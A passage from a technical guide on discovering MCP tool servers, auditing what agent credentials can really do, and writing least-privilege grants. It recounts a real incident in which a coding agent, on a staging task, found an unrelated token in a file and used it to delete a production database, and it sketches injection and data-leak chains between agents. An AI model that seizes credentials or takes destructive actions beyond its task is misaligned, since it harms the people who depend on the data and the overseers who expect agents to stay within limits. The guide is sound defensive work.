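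Stored lists can also be out of date. Under the July revision, every list carries a lifetime during which a client may reuse its copy. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), the lifetime is five minutes and the tools change before it runs out. The server can send a notice of the change, but now only to clients that have asked for such notices. An inventory program should ask for them and request a fresh list each time it runs.

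`tools/list` omits tools behind a filter by design, so the code and the logs are the main evidence for them. If the code is unavailable and nobody has called the tool, it will be missing from all three lists. The inventory can at least record that nobody has seen the server's code.

### Two surveys of remote servers

In 2026 a university team and an independent researcher each searched the public internet for tool servers. Their results show how well discovery works without anyone's cooperation.

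In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected devices and services to look for text typical of MCP, such as `tools/list`. After removing repeated addresses, they had 28,715 candidates. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid answer. The other 72% were dead, unreachable or not MCP servers. Two researchers checked 100 of the confirmed servers by hand and found one mistake.

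That check shows that nearly all the confirmed servers were real, but not how many others the search missed. The total also includes duplicates. Zhou and colleagues examined 1,118 of the servers that used OAuth and discarded 387 as duplicates, such as several copies of one service.

Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% required no authentication, 29.00% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. A search of consent records could therefore have found fewer than a third of them. Most of the open servers sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one belonged to a company's customer management system. Although it was meant for internal use, anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

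The 40.55% figure may overstate how many servers would carry out a stranger's call. Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that the earlier survey measured authentication without calling the tools. In one of Padilla's searches, 106 of 464 servers (23%) exposed tools that a caller could use without a credential. The two samples differ too much to compare directly, but both contain many open servers.

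Padilla searched eleven sources, including software package registries, directories of MCP servers and public records of website certificates, and repeated the search four times in July 2026.

| Date | Candidates | Confirmed servers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Not recorded | 72 |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later, and 25 new ones had appeared. Padilla attributes the losses to short-lived deployments: previews of unfinished work, automated tests, and laptops that go online and offline.

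Some of the 193 may simply have failed to answer. The number of confirmed servers more than tripled between 18 and 21 July while candidates rose by only 13%, which suggests that the results depended partly on the search. A server can also come back at a new address and look like a different one. The highest-risk servers were more stable. Of 41 that Padilla rated critical, 9 (22%) had disappeared by 24 July.

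Neither survey covers local servers, and a company's internal servers may last longer than public ones. But for any server, the chance that it is running during a search depends on how long it runs and how often searches take place. A server that runs for three days has a 10% chance (3 in 30) if searches take place every 30 days and a 43% chance if they are weekly. Daily searches will coincide with it at least once.

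An annual or quarterly inventory is therefore too infrequent for anything short-lived. A reasonable schedule would collect traffic and call logs continuously, scan machines and cloud accounts at least daily, and ask people again whenever something unexplained turns up. Frequent scans can be quick. The detector by Canale and Soulis runs every hour and takes about 0.15 seconds per scan. After a few weeks, the organisation can replace the 41.6% with its own figure by counting how many servers disappear between two searches.

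The scanning method also needs updating, because both surveys confirmed servers by sending the `initialize` message, which the July revision removed. To find servers that have dropped this message, a current scanner should also send `server/discover`, which the Model Context Protocol now requires servers to support.

Outsiders also search for MCP servers and the configuration files of AI assistants. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) describes 14 days of logs from one small web host, in which somebody was systematically looking for both, although the host had neither.

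### The inventory record

The inventory lists everything the search finds, approved or not. Copying it into the register, which lists only approved tools, would approve every shadow server at once.

One row for each combination of agent and tool is enough detail for writing grants later. This is the row for the shop's refunds, turned on its side to fit:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | support-agent |
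| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Purpose | Refund orders that arrive broken |
| Server | shop-tools, at `https://tools.shop.example/mcp` |
| Tool | `issue_refund` |
| Version | 1.4.2 |
| Credential | Payment key ending in 7Q2, in the server's settings |
| Systems reached | Payment system |
| Date last seen | 4 December 2026, in the call log |

Software can fill in some of these fields. For example, StepSecurity sells a product that lists each server on developers' machines, whether it is local or remote, and which agent programs have it in their configuration. A person usually has to supply the server's purpose, and also its owner unless somebody tagged the server. Either can be recorded as "unknown", but servers with no known owner should be investigated first.

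The developer's laptop from the earlier example gets its own row. If its key also ends in 7Q2, sorting the inventory by credential puts the two rows together. The shared ending suggests that a forgotten test can still issue real refunds. Whoever runs the search should then compare fingerprints of the full keys to confirm the match.

The inventory should record each server's version with the same care, because NSA warns that a server can often gain new capabilities after approval without anyone reviewing the change. It should also keep a server's row after the server disappears. The date last seen shows how long the server has been gone, and the row helps someone recognise it if it returns at another address.

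### Estimating what the search missed

A search that finds 63 servers might have found nearly all the servers in use or only half. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's estimate that security teams see about a third of the AI systems in use at their organisations, but it comes from a study of the vendor's own customers and may not apply elsewhere. An organisation can measure how much its own search finds by planting test servers and counting how many the search detects.

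Somebody outside the search team sets up, say, 20 harmless servers and agents of different kinds. Some are in configuration files on laptops, others are in repositories or cloud accounts, and a few are scripts that run only occasionally. None has a working credential for a real system, and each has a removal date. The search team knows about the test but not where the items are.

Suppose they find 14 of the 20, or 70%, and also find 63 real servers. The estimated total number of real servers is then 63 ÷ 0.7 = 90, so about 27 are still missing. With only 20 test items, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 46% to 88%, which gives a range of about 72 to 138 for the total.

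The result for each kind of item is often more useful than the total. Canale and Soulis planted three agents to probe the limits of their detector, and it missed all three. One reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, one ran for only five seconds, and one ran inside a Linux environment on a Windows machine. If a detector misses every agent of some kind, the organisation needs another source of evidence, because repeating the same scan will not help.

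Repeated scans do help find intermittent agents. In another test, Canale and Soulis scanned an intermittent agent 40 times at random intervals and found it in 15 scans, or 38%. At that rate, five independent scans would find it at least once about 90% of the time. The scans must be irregularly timed, though. When they fell at nearly the same moments of every run, they found the agent three times in one set of five runs and never in another set.

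Comparing two sources gives a second estimate without planting anything. Suppose configuration files reveal 40 remote servers, network traffic reveals 30, and 20 appear in both. Traffic reveals half of the 40, so if it reveals half of all remote servers, the total is about 60. The two sources together reveal 50, so about 10 are still undiscovered. Ecologists use this calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations.

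The calculation assumes that appearing in one source doesn't make a server more or less likely to appear in the other. A popular server that everyone has configured and uses daily will appear in both, which makes the estimate too low. The calculation has to exclude local servers, since they can never appear in the traffic. Planted servers have a similar weakness, because they resemble the shadow servers somebody thought of, and the detection rate may be much lower for an agent whose owner is trying to hide it.

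## Working out what each credential and tool can really do

An inventory can record a credential correctly without showing what it permits. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent used a token that the company's founder, Jer Crane, had created to manage web domains.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where developers test changes, and hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the job. It then sent Railway's programming interface (API) a single `volumeDelete`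 request with the identifier of a volume that held live customer data. The deletion took nine seconds.

Crane writes that when he created the token, nothing warned him that it could also delete production volumes. He says he would never have stored it if he had known. In his view, every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything.

Railway agrees about the request but not about the choice of tokens. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes for the company that the token was account-scoped, the broadest of four kinds, and that a suitable narrower kind existed. He concedes that the creation page didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* describes the four:

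- An *account token* can do whatever its owner can do, in every workspace.
- A *workspace token* works in one workspace.
- A *project token* works in one environment of one project, such as staging.
- An *OAuth token* carries the permissions that a user has approved for an outside application.

So Crane was wrong that no token could be restricted to one environment, but he seems to have been right that tokens couldn't be restricted to particular operations. The documentation mentions no way to limit the first three kinds to operations such as domain changes. A project token for staging could not have accessed production. But if the domains belonged to production, the narrowest token for Crane's purpose would have been a project token for production, which might also have been able to delete the volume.

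Railway restored the deleted data, according to its statement to Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*) and a later one from Crane reported by Information Age. Crane had first restored a three-month-old backup because the newer ones seemed to have been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps disaster backups off site. Railway's *Changelog #0288* extends the existing 48-hour delay on dashboard deletions to deletions made through the API. This makes such a deletion reversible, but an account token still permits everything it did before.

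Some reports, such as ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), date the incident to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane calls 23 April the day before the incident, which puts it on the 24th, the date Live Science also gives.

When critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." How the agent got access may matter for deciding who was at fault, but it doesn't change what the agent could do. Parkinson and colleagues, in their paper on elastic least privilege, define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause the surrounding systems to do at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. By that definition, the agent's effective authority included deleting the production volume as soon as it could read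 the file.

### Documented, effective and used permissions

Three sets of operations describe each agent's position. Each entry in these sets pairs an operation with a resource, so deleting a staging volume and deleting a production volume are separate entries.

- *Documented (D):* the operations that a grant, a register entry or another approved record allows the agent.
- *Effective (E):* the operations that the agent can in fact perform.
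- *Used (U):* the operations that it has successfully performed in some recent period, such as the last 90 days.

Subtracting one set from another identifies three problems. Undocumented scope is E minus D, the operations the agent can perform but nobody has recorded. Surplus is E minus U, the operations it can perform but hasn't. Stale records are D minus E, the recorded operations that no longer work. For the PocketOS token, D was adding and removing domains, and E was everything Crane's own account could do.

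Suppose the online shop examines its support agent and finds 60 operations in E. The shop's records list 16 operations, of which 14 are in E. The logs show that the agent used 11 operations, of which 9 are in the records. Permissions didn't change during the period, so all 11 operations in U are also in E.

| Group | In D | In E | In U | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded and used | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
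| Recorded but unused | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| Used without a record | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Neither recorded nor used | No | Yes | No | 44 |
| Recorded but impossible | Yes | No | No | 2 |

The undocumented scope is 46 operations (60 − 14), the surplus is 49 (60 − 11), and 2 records (16 − 14) are stale. The undocumented scope and the surplus share 44 operations, so adding 46 and 49 would count those 44 twice.

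The shop should start with the 2 operations that the agent uses without a record, which might be cancelling an order and changing a delivery address. Either real work depends on something nobody approved, or the agent is doing something it shouldn't, and the agent's owner can usually say which. The shop should settle this before the larger clean-up, because cutting E down to match D straight away would switch off both operations without warning, and customers might find they can't change a delivery address.

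The 44 that are neither recorded nor used come next, and they probably carry most of the danger. At PocketOS, `volumeDelete` presumably belonged to this group until it ran. The shop should start with operations that destroy data, move money or change permissions. If one of them could do irreversible damage, the shop should remove it immediately, before asking about the other 2. Some providers supply a rough order. Parkinson and colleagues note that AWS, Amazon's cloud service, classifies every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. Write covers creating and deleting, though, so somebody still has to pick out the deletions.

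Someone should ask the owner of the 5 recorded but unused operations whether they are still needed, because 90 days of summer logs won't include a job that runs at Christmas. The 2 stale records are the least urgent, but they should eventually be removed because somebody who later reconnects the old system could mistake them for approval.

These counts depend on how finely the shop divides operations, and a single tool can cover many of them. *AuthorityLens* (2026), an analysis of coding agents, found that a configuration with only a few built-in tools could have authority over hundreds of different outcomes, because a tool that runs general commands can do so much. The PocketOS deletion was one such command. An agent with a command line can use any credential in any file it can read, so its E has to include everything those credentials permit.

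### Establishing E

The inventory lists the credentials and tools the agent is supposed to use. If the agent can read files or run commands, somebody also has to log in as the account it runs under and check which other credentials that account can read. Every credential, whether listed or found this way, then needs the same examination.

#### Read the policy

The policy is what the issuing system checks to decide what the credential permits, such as a role, a list of scopes or a token type. It does not include the credential's name or purpose. Crane intended to use his token for domains, but that intention did not limit what the token permitted.

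Many policies define permissions by reference to something outside the policy. For example, a Railway account token has the same permissions as its owner, so working out what it can do requires looking up the owner's access. Its permissions also grow when the owner joins another workspace.

Several policies can also apply at once. On AWS, a permissions boundary limits what an identity's own policies can grant, so those policies alone may overstate E. They may also understate E, because a policy attached to a storage bucket can give access to an identity whose own policy never mentions the bucket.

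#### Use the provider's access analyser

Cloud providers offer software that analyses such rules. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer has been able to look for unused access since late 2023, and Parkinson and colleagues cite it as an example of software that proposes removing unused permissions. In the terms used here, it estimates E minus U.

It cannot calculate E minus D, because it does not take the shop's grants and approvals as input. It also covers only AWS. An analyser in one cloud account would not have found a Railway token in a file on a developer's machine, so its report describes the agent's cloud identity but not its other credentials.

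#### Compare with the full list of operations

People who read a policy tend to look for the operations they already have in mind, and a full list of what the API offers prompts them to consider the others. Railway's API can return this list through a feature called introspection, and Railway documents an option that includes parts it is retiring. That option is worth using because the PocketOS agent called a path that Abdelwahab describes as legacy, and that path lacked the dashboard's delay.

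The list covers what the API can do for anyone, so it gives an upper limit on what the credential can do. The reviewer then marks each entry as permitted, refused or unknown according to the policy. For an account token, the policy will often permit every entry.

#### Read the tool's code

A tool server can narrow what a credential permits. The shop's payment key might allow any refund, while the code of `issue_refund` rejects amounts above £50. The £50 limit holds if the agent can use the key only through that tool, but an agent that can read the key itself can bypass the tool. The predefined tools on Railway's own MCP server also restrict only the calls that pass through that server, although Abdelwahab writes that they make it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

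A tool's code is better evidence of what it can do than its description. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that no central authority checks that descriptions fully cover what tools do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues measured the mismatch between descriptions and code in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026). They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, and 17,030 of the tools had both a description and code to compare. A language model judged each pair twice, once prompted to confirm a match and once to find a mismatch, and a further prompt settled disagreements.

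The method flagged 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those it compared, and 35% of servers had at least one. Among them were:

- a tool that claims to convert PDF files locally but uploads them to an outside service;
- a tool that claims only to echo a message but adds a secret key from the server's settings;
- a tool that promises to ask for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, and places it without asking.

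The true share is probably lower than 11.2%. On a test set of real tools, the method had 96.00% precision (the share of its flags that were correct) and found 97.46% of the mismatches. Those figures and its 96.75% accuracy imply that about half of the test tools were mismatched. When mismatches are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. If the method had the same error rates in the survey, about a third of its flags there were false and the true share was nearer 8%.

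Some mismatches don't enlarge E. In the most common kind, 35.4% of the total, a tool claimed more than its code could do. Copying such a claim into the shop's records creates a stale record. The exception is a tool that claims a safeguard it doesn't have, like the one that places orders. Undeclared side effects, 24.8% of the total, are the most likely to surprise someone who has read only the description.

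Software can do some of this reading. *AgentBound* (2025) describes a generator that lists which of 17 capabilities a server needs, such as running commands or reading environment variables. Across 48 servers, its output matched lists written by people in 787 of 816 cases, or 96%. The output is a good first draft, but 20 of the 48 lists contained at least one error, and many of the matches must have been for capabilities that a server plainly lacked. The categories are also broad. "Reads environment variables" doesn't show whether a server reads its language setting or the payment key, and one developer asked for the exact variables to be listed.

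#### Probe a test copy

Reading leaves some questions open, particularly where several rules interact. *AuthorityLens* used source code to work out what configurations of three coding agents could do, then ran targeted probes where the answer depended on such interactions. An organisation can do the same with its own credentials:

1. Build a copy of the system with invented data, under a separate account.
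2. Create a credential there of the same kind and with the same policy as the real one.
3. Attempt each doubtful operation on something disposable.
4. Record whether the system permitted it, refused it or gave an unclear answer.

The separate account is essential. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token also worked in production. A tester who called `volumeDelete` with that token and the wrong identifier would have caused the same accident.

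When Railway's API refuses a call for lack of permission, it returns status 200, which normally means success, and puts "Not Authorized" in the body. A script that checked only status codes would therefore record every such refusal as a permission. Status 400 means the request was malformed, and 429 means the tester has sent too many requests, so neither shows whether the credential has permission. Unclear results should count as permitted until someone resolves them.

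#### Operations that create permissions

An agent that can create tokens, edit roles or add itself to a group can enlarge its own E, because it can then do whatever the new permission allows. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in 1976 that working out everything a principal could eventually acquire in this way is hard in general. In practice, it is safest to treat an agent that can grant a permission as already having that permission.

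#### Repeat the work

E can also grow without anyone at the organisation doing anything. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a remote server whose update adds a `delete_repository` tool, which almost all agent programs would pick up while running. Railway adds to its API without changing the version number. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes how users who click "Always Allow" without reviewing what they are allowing gradually give an agent more permissions than they intended. Shen and colleagues add that nobody revokes a server's scopes when the feature that needed them is removed.

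D stays the same through all of this, so a comparison that was accurate in March can be wrong by June. The shop should repeat the comparison whenever a server, role or credential changes, and also on a fixed schedule to catch unannounced changes.

### Why logs show U and never E

Logs can't replace these checks because they list only the operations that have been called, so a permission that nobody has used does not appear in them. If PocketOS had used its token only for domains, a complete log up to the morning of 24 April would have contained only domain changes. Anyone who inferred the token's permissions from that log would have concluded, as Crane already believed, that it was a domain token.

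Each successful call proves only that one operation was in E at that moment, so a longer log can only raise the minimum. For example, no number of domain changes shows that a token cannot delete a volume. A refused call is more informative because it shows that one operation was outside E, but agents don't systematically attempt everything they shouldn't be able to do, so the probes are needed to test those operations.

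For the same reason, an access analyser needs both the policies, which give it E, and the activity records, which give it U. Without the policies, it would have no E to subtract U from.

U also doesn't show what an agent ought to be allowed, because it includes mistakes and possibly an attacker's calls. Parkinson and colleagues similarly argue that repeated use of a permission is evidence that an agent needs it, but not that the agent can safely hold it permanently. Setting each agent's permissions to match its logs would remove the surplus, but would also approve the 2 unrecorded operations without anyone reviewing them.

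### Permissions that are harmful together

A reviewer who checks E one line at a time can miss a harmful combination, even if E is complete and accurate. For instance, the shop's support agent may read customers' messages, look up their records and send email, which together are enough to leak private data.

#### Within one agent

Checking every combination by hand is hopeless. With 60 operations there are 1,770 pairs and 34,220 sets of three. Labels make it manageable. Parkinson and colleagues adopt a rule that Meta published in 2025 as the Agents Rule of Two, which uses three properties:

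- the operation brings in untrusted input;
- it gives access to sensitive data;
- it can send information out or change something.

Somebody labels each of the 60 operations once. Any agent whose operations together cover all three properties needs attention, and this includes the support agent.

Revoking a permission partway through a job may be too late. Once the agent has read a customer's record, the contents stay in its model's working text, even if the agent can no longer open the record. Parkinson and colleagues therefore keep a label on the session until the agent discards that text. If an agent has read private data and a stranger's message, both facts still count when it later asks to send an email.

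The rule depends on correct labels. *Options, Not Clicks* describes a chain in which an agent reads sensitive data, compresses it and sends it out with a general network tool. Compression looks harmless and would probably get no label, but it can hide the data from a filter that searches outgoing messages for names or card numbers. The rule still catches the chain if the other operations have correct labels, but misses it if the network tool's label omits its outside connection.

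#### Across several agents

Dividing the permissions among several agents doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the shop lets a second agent approve refunds above £50 based on the notes attached to the order. The support agent can't approve them, but it writes the notes. A customer who can influence the support agent can therefore influence the approval, even though each agent's own permissions look sensible.

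Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, sets out a way to search for such arrangements from permissions alone, before any agent runs. The analysis places every resource in a tree of the organisation, with divisions, departments and teams as branches. It then measures how far apart two actions are by the resources they touch:

```
distance = F × 2^-(2k + 1)
```

Here *k* is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both resources, counting the whole organisation as 0. *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, taken from the more sensitive of the two. Resources in different top-level divisions have a base distance of 1/2, and each further level they share divides it by four. Since *F* can at most double the result, a difference in sensitivity never outweighs a difference of one level in the tree. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

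The next step is to find out which agents can influence each other. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, such as a queue or an order note. If two agents can exchange messages directly, Parisel assumes influence in both directions, because even a reply can carry planted instructions. For a shared resource, the strength of the influence is the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. The analysis keeps the links at or above a threshold that the organisation chooses, and joins them into chains. It then looks for three harmful combinations:

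- *Authorisation composition:* an agent can approve another's access and can also influence what that other agent does.
- *Decision manipulation:* an agent can influence the one that approves its own access, as in the shop's refunds.
- *Cross-domain composition:* agents linked by influence can between them reach two areas that the organisation wants to keep apart.

Parisel's worked example has ten agents in an invented company. One agent requests the release of something in the finance department, and can write a market-risk report and add evidence to a review queue. A second agent reads that queue, decides on the release and can also read an engineering deployment policy. Of the resources these two agents can access, the risk report and the deployment policy are furthest apart. They belong to different departments of the same division. With a sensitivity factor of 1.75, their distance is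 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875, which just reaches the example's threshold. The requester can influence its own approver, so the analysis reports decision manipulation. Neither agent breaches the separate limit of 0.5 on how widely any one agent's authority may spread.

The analysis flags this link only because the approver can read the deployment policy, which has little to do with the danger. Without that access, the greatest distance would be 1.75 × 1/32 = 0.055, between the risk report and the review queue, both in finance. The link would fall below the threshold, so the analysis would report nothing, although the requester would still supply the evidence for its own approval. A threshold of zero would catch this case, but it would also flag every ordinary approval in which one agent sends another a request. Someone would then have to check, for each approval, whether the approver has any source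 of evidence besides the requester.

Calculating the distances takes little computation. For 20 agents with 60 actions each, a program compares at most about 1.4 million pairs. Most of the work is drawing the tree, labelling the resources and recording which approvals grant which access, and Parisel offers no method for checking that people have done this correctly. The analysis also leaves out time and the order of events, so it can flag chains that could never happen and miss others that could. No trial on a real organisation has yet shown how often its warnings are useful.

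The method has two further limits that would have mattered at PocketOS. Its sensitivity labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability, so they don't address the loss of a system that people depend on. And because distance depends only on the resources, reading a database and deleting it count the same. Parisel leaves a severity scale for operations to future work, so an organisation that uses the method now should list its destructive operations separately.

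The analysis also takes each agent's permissions as given. These permissions have to come from E, and they include any credentials that the agent could find for itself. If PocketOS had listed its token as one for managing domains, the calculation would have left out the production volume.

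## Writing explicit grants

Comparing effective with documented permissions gives the shop a list of operations to keep, remove or question. Somebody then has to write a grant for each one it keeps. The inventory row for refunds supplies about half of what the grant needs:

| Inventory row | What it becomes in the grant |
|---|---|
| Agent | The holder, once the shop has decided whether a customer must be involved too |
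| Server and tool | The same entries |
| Version | The only version that the grant covers |
| Purpose | Limits on which orders and what amounts |
| Owner | The same person, if they agree to answer for it |
| Credential, systems reached | Nothing: these stay in the inventory |
| Date last seen | Nothing: the grant has an expiry date instead |

The grant sets what the agent may use from now on, while the row only describes what it uses now. The grant's limits therefore come from the purpose. If the shop took them from the payment key, the grant would allow refunds on any order.

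In May 2026, six national cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). One of its invented scenarios shows what could happen without limits on an agent's permissions. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

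The agencies recommend limiting access to the exact resources, operations and times needed. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also asks developers to limit the tools available to each agent, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recommends against letting agents use administrator privileges. This advice is widely shared but general. The six agencies list more than a hundred practices without ranking them or giving evidence of how much each one helps, so the writer of a grant still has to make most of the choices in it.

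### Whose permission the call uses

The holder can be the agent, the user it works for, or both together.

Giving the agent its own identity can take little work, as OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals* shows for an issue tracker. OpenFGA is an open-source program that stores permissions as relations between people, programs and things. In the example, the developer adds `agent` as a type of member and makes a triage agent a member of one project. The rules that already apply to people then let the agent read the project's issues but not delete them. The agent's own name appears in the logs, and an administrator can remove its access without affecting anyone else. The six agencies also want each agent to be a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates.

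On its own, though, an agent identity lets every customer use all of the agent's permissions. If the support agent may refund any order up to £50, a customer who types another customer's order number, 4418, still gets that order refunded.

Using the customer's identity instead would prevent that, because she has access only to her own orders. It also saves writing new grants. But the agent can then do everything its user can, which matters more when the user is an employee. An assistant that acts as the finance director could approve invoices when she has only asked for a summary of them, and the logs would not distinguish her actions from the assistant's.

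The remaining option is to allow a call only where the two sets of permissions overlap. Under the definition in *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a user with access to the resource must have delegated to the agent, directly or through other agents, and the agent must have a live session in the part of the organisation that contains the resource. In the paper's example, Bob can view an engineering folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can view the folder until the hour ends or somebody removes its session. By the same definition, it would lose access if Bob lost his, which fits OpenFGA's description of such permissions as "delegated, not copied".

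At the shop, the support agent may read orders and refund up to £50. A customer may see her own orders, ask for refunds on them and change her address. The overlap between their permissions is reading her own orders and refunding them up to £50. It excludes other people's orders, and the address change, which the agent has no permission to make.

The overlap is the best default for an agent that serves people, but it requires the shop to write down what customers may ask for, because customers have no permissions in the payment system. Jobs that run with no user present need another arrangement. Ibrahim and Li hold that an agent should act only under a user's delegation, so the stock manager would delegate the nightly count to the stock agent. Granting permissions to the agent alone is simpler, but the grant must be tightly limited because no user's permissions narrow it further.

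### How fine to make it

A grant can stop at the server or go further, and each further level closes a gap that the previous one leaves:

| Level | The support agent may... | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Server | use `shop-tools` | Every tool, including future ones |
| Tool | call `issue_refund` | Any order and any amount |
| Arguments | do so for this customer's orders, up to £50 | Whatever data the tool returns |
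| Data returned | receive only a reference and a status | Other agents it gives work to |
| Sub-agents | not pass the permission on | |

A server-level grant is defensible when all the tools read the same harmless data, such as delivery times. If any tool on the server can make changes, each tool should have at least its own grant. Limiting a tool's arguments is worth the extra effort when the potential harm depends on their values, as with amounts, file paths and recipients. OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* gives a Slack example in which one task may send messages to any channel and another only to one named channel.

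The tool's developer has to help implement limits on returned data, because the check takes place while the tool runs. In OpenFGA's *Authorization for MCP Servers*, an administrator and a content editor may both call `get_documents`, but the tool includes private documents only for the administrator. Whatever a tool returns stays in the model's working text, so the shop's `read_order` tool could similarly leave out the delivery address when an agent needs only the order's status.

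An agent that delegates work to a second agent may also need to give it permissions. OpenFGA recommends that a sub-agent start with no permissions, then either share those of the original task or receive a narrower set. Ibrahim and Li add a maximum delegation depth, where zero forbids an agent from passing on any permissions. They consider OAuth a poor fit for long chains because each agent would need another token nested inside the last. The six agencies want delegation to include an expiry time and a record of the grants behind it. A maximum depth of zero is a sensible starting point until somebody shows that an agent needs more.

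Limits this fine would require thousands of roles if the shop created one for each customer. It can instead make the customer a variable in the limit, as in "orders placed by the customer in this session", so that one grant covers everybody. The number of grants then grows with the number of agents and tools. Five agents with eight tools each need 40 grants, or fewer if agents with the same job share a role. Ibrahim and Li's method also leaves an organisation's existing rules for people unchanged and derives the agents' access from them. OpenFGA advises against using the shortcut of a production grant to `agent:*`, which covers every agent.

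### When no grant is the smallest

Least privilege tells the writer to choose the smallest grant that does the job, but sometimes there isn't one. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives the example of reading project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Either of two scopes is enough:

- `bigquery` covers 286 operations in 10 services, and some of them write data.
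- `cloud-platform.read-only` covers 565 operations in 27 services and is Google's read-only option.

Neither scope covers everything in the other. An approver worried about damage to data would choose the read-only scope, while one worried about leaks might choose `bigquery`.

Xu checked the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish and found no single smallest grant for 3.2% of tasks built from Google's resource groups, or for about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates for real agents' work may differ.

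A vendor's risk rating may not be enough to choose between permissions. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4. Two that let an application list and create permission grants are both rated 4, but one covers 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and the other covers 11.

Leaving the choice to a model is also risky. Xu offered six leading models a choice of sufficient grants, some larger than necessary, and compared the grants on four measures: operations, writes, services reached and administrative power. In 22.1% of 1,708 decisions, the model picked a grant that another option matched or beat on every measure. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

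### How long it lasts

In OpenFGA's task-based guide, a permission can last for one task, for one session, or across all of an agent's sessions when the user chooses "always allow". It can also expire after a set time, such as ten minutes, or after a set number of calls.

Frequent, low-value work, such as small refunds, suits a grant of a few months, because the owner would give the same answer if asked every day. Rare and dangerous operations, such as deleting a database, suit a grant that lasts only as long as the job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend just-in-time credentials for these operations. Every grant should have an end date, because otherwise nothing prompts anyone to check whether the agent still needs it. The owner needs a reminder a few weeks before that date. Without one, refunds will stop without warning when the grant expires, and the owner will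 probably choose a much later date next time.

A token can remain valid after its grant is withdrawn. Ibrahim and Li point out that a token's contents are fixed once it is issued. If a token lasts an hour and the shop withdraws the grant after five minutes, a server that checks only the token will accept calls for another 55 minutes.

Access can also continue after the user has left. A refresh token lets a client obtain new access tokens without the user coming back, so access can last even when each access token is short-lived. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the July revision of the protocol describes how clients can request refresh tokens, which helps agents whose work continues long after the user has left. The grant should specify what happens when the user signs out. For the shop's refunds, the permission should end at sign-out.

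### What MCP scopes can express

OAuth scopes are the built-in way to limit a caller under the Model Context Protocol. Suppose the shop's server requires the scope `orders:read` for its `read_order` tool and `refunds:write` for `issue_refund`. The support agent has a token with only `orders:read` and tries to issue a refund. The server refuses, with a reply like this (slightly abridged):

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
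WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="refunds:write"
```

The specification of 28 July 2026 then sets out a procedure called step-up authorization:

1. The client reads the missing scope from the reply. The server should list everything the call needs at once, to avoid a series of separate requests.
2. The client adds this to the scopes it requested before, and asks the authorization server for `orders:read refunds:write`.
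3. The authorization server consults the user if necessary and issues a new token.
4. The client repeats the call, and gives up if it still fails after a few attempts.

An agent that acts on its own behalf may follow the same procedure or stop. It has no user to consult, so the authorization server should refuse any scope that the agent's grants don't cover.

Step 2 is the union rule. Without it, the new token would cover refunds but no longer cover reading orders. Xu found that requesting scopes one step at a time led to the smallest set sufficient for the whole workflow in at least 98.8% of 23,448 simulated Google workflows. But scopes only accumulate, so by the end of a long session the token covers every tool the agent has used. The shop can limit this by starting each customer's session with a new token and an empty list of earlier requests. The rule also counts scopes that the client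 has *requested*, which could include one that the user refused.

The first token can already be too broad, because the client requests every advertised scope if the initial 401 response doesn't specify any. The shop can prevent this by advertising only `orders:read`.

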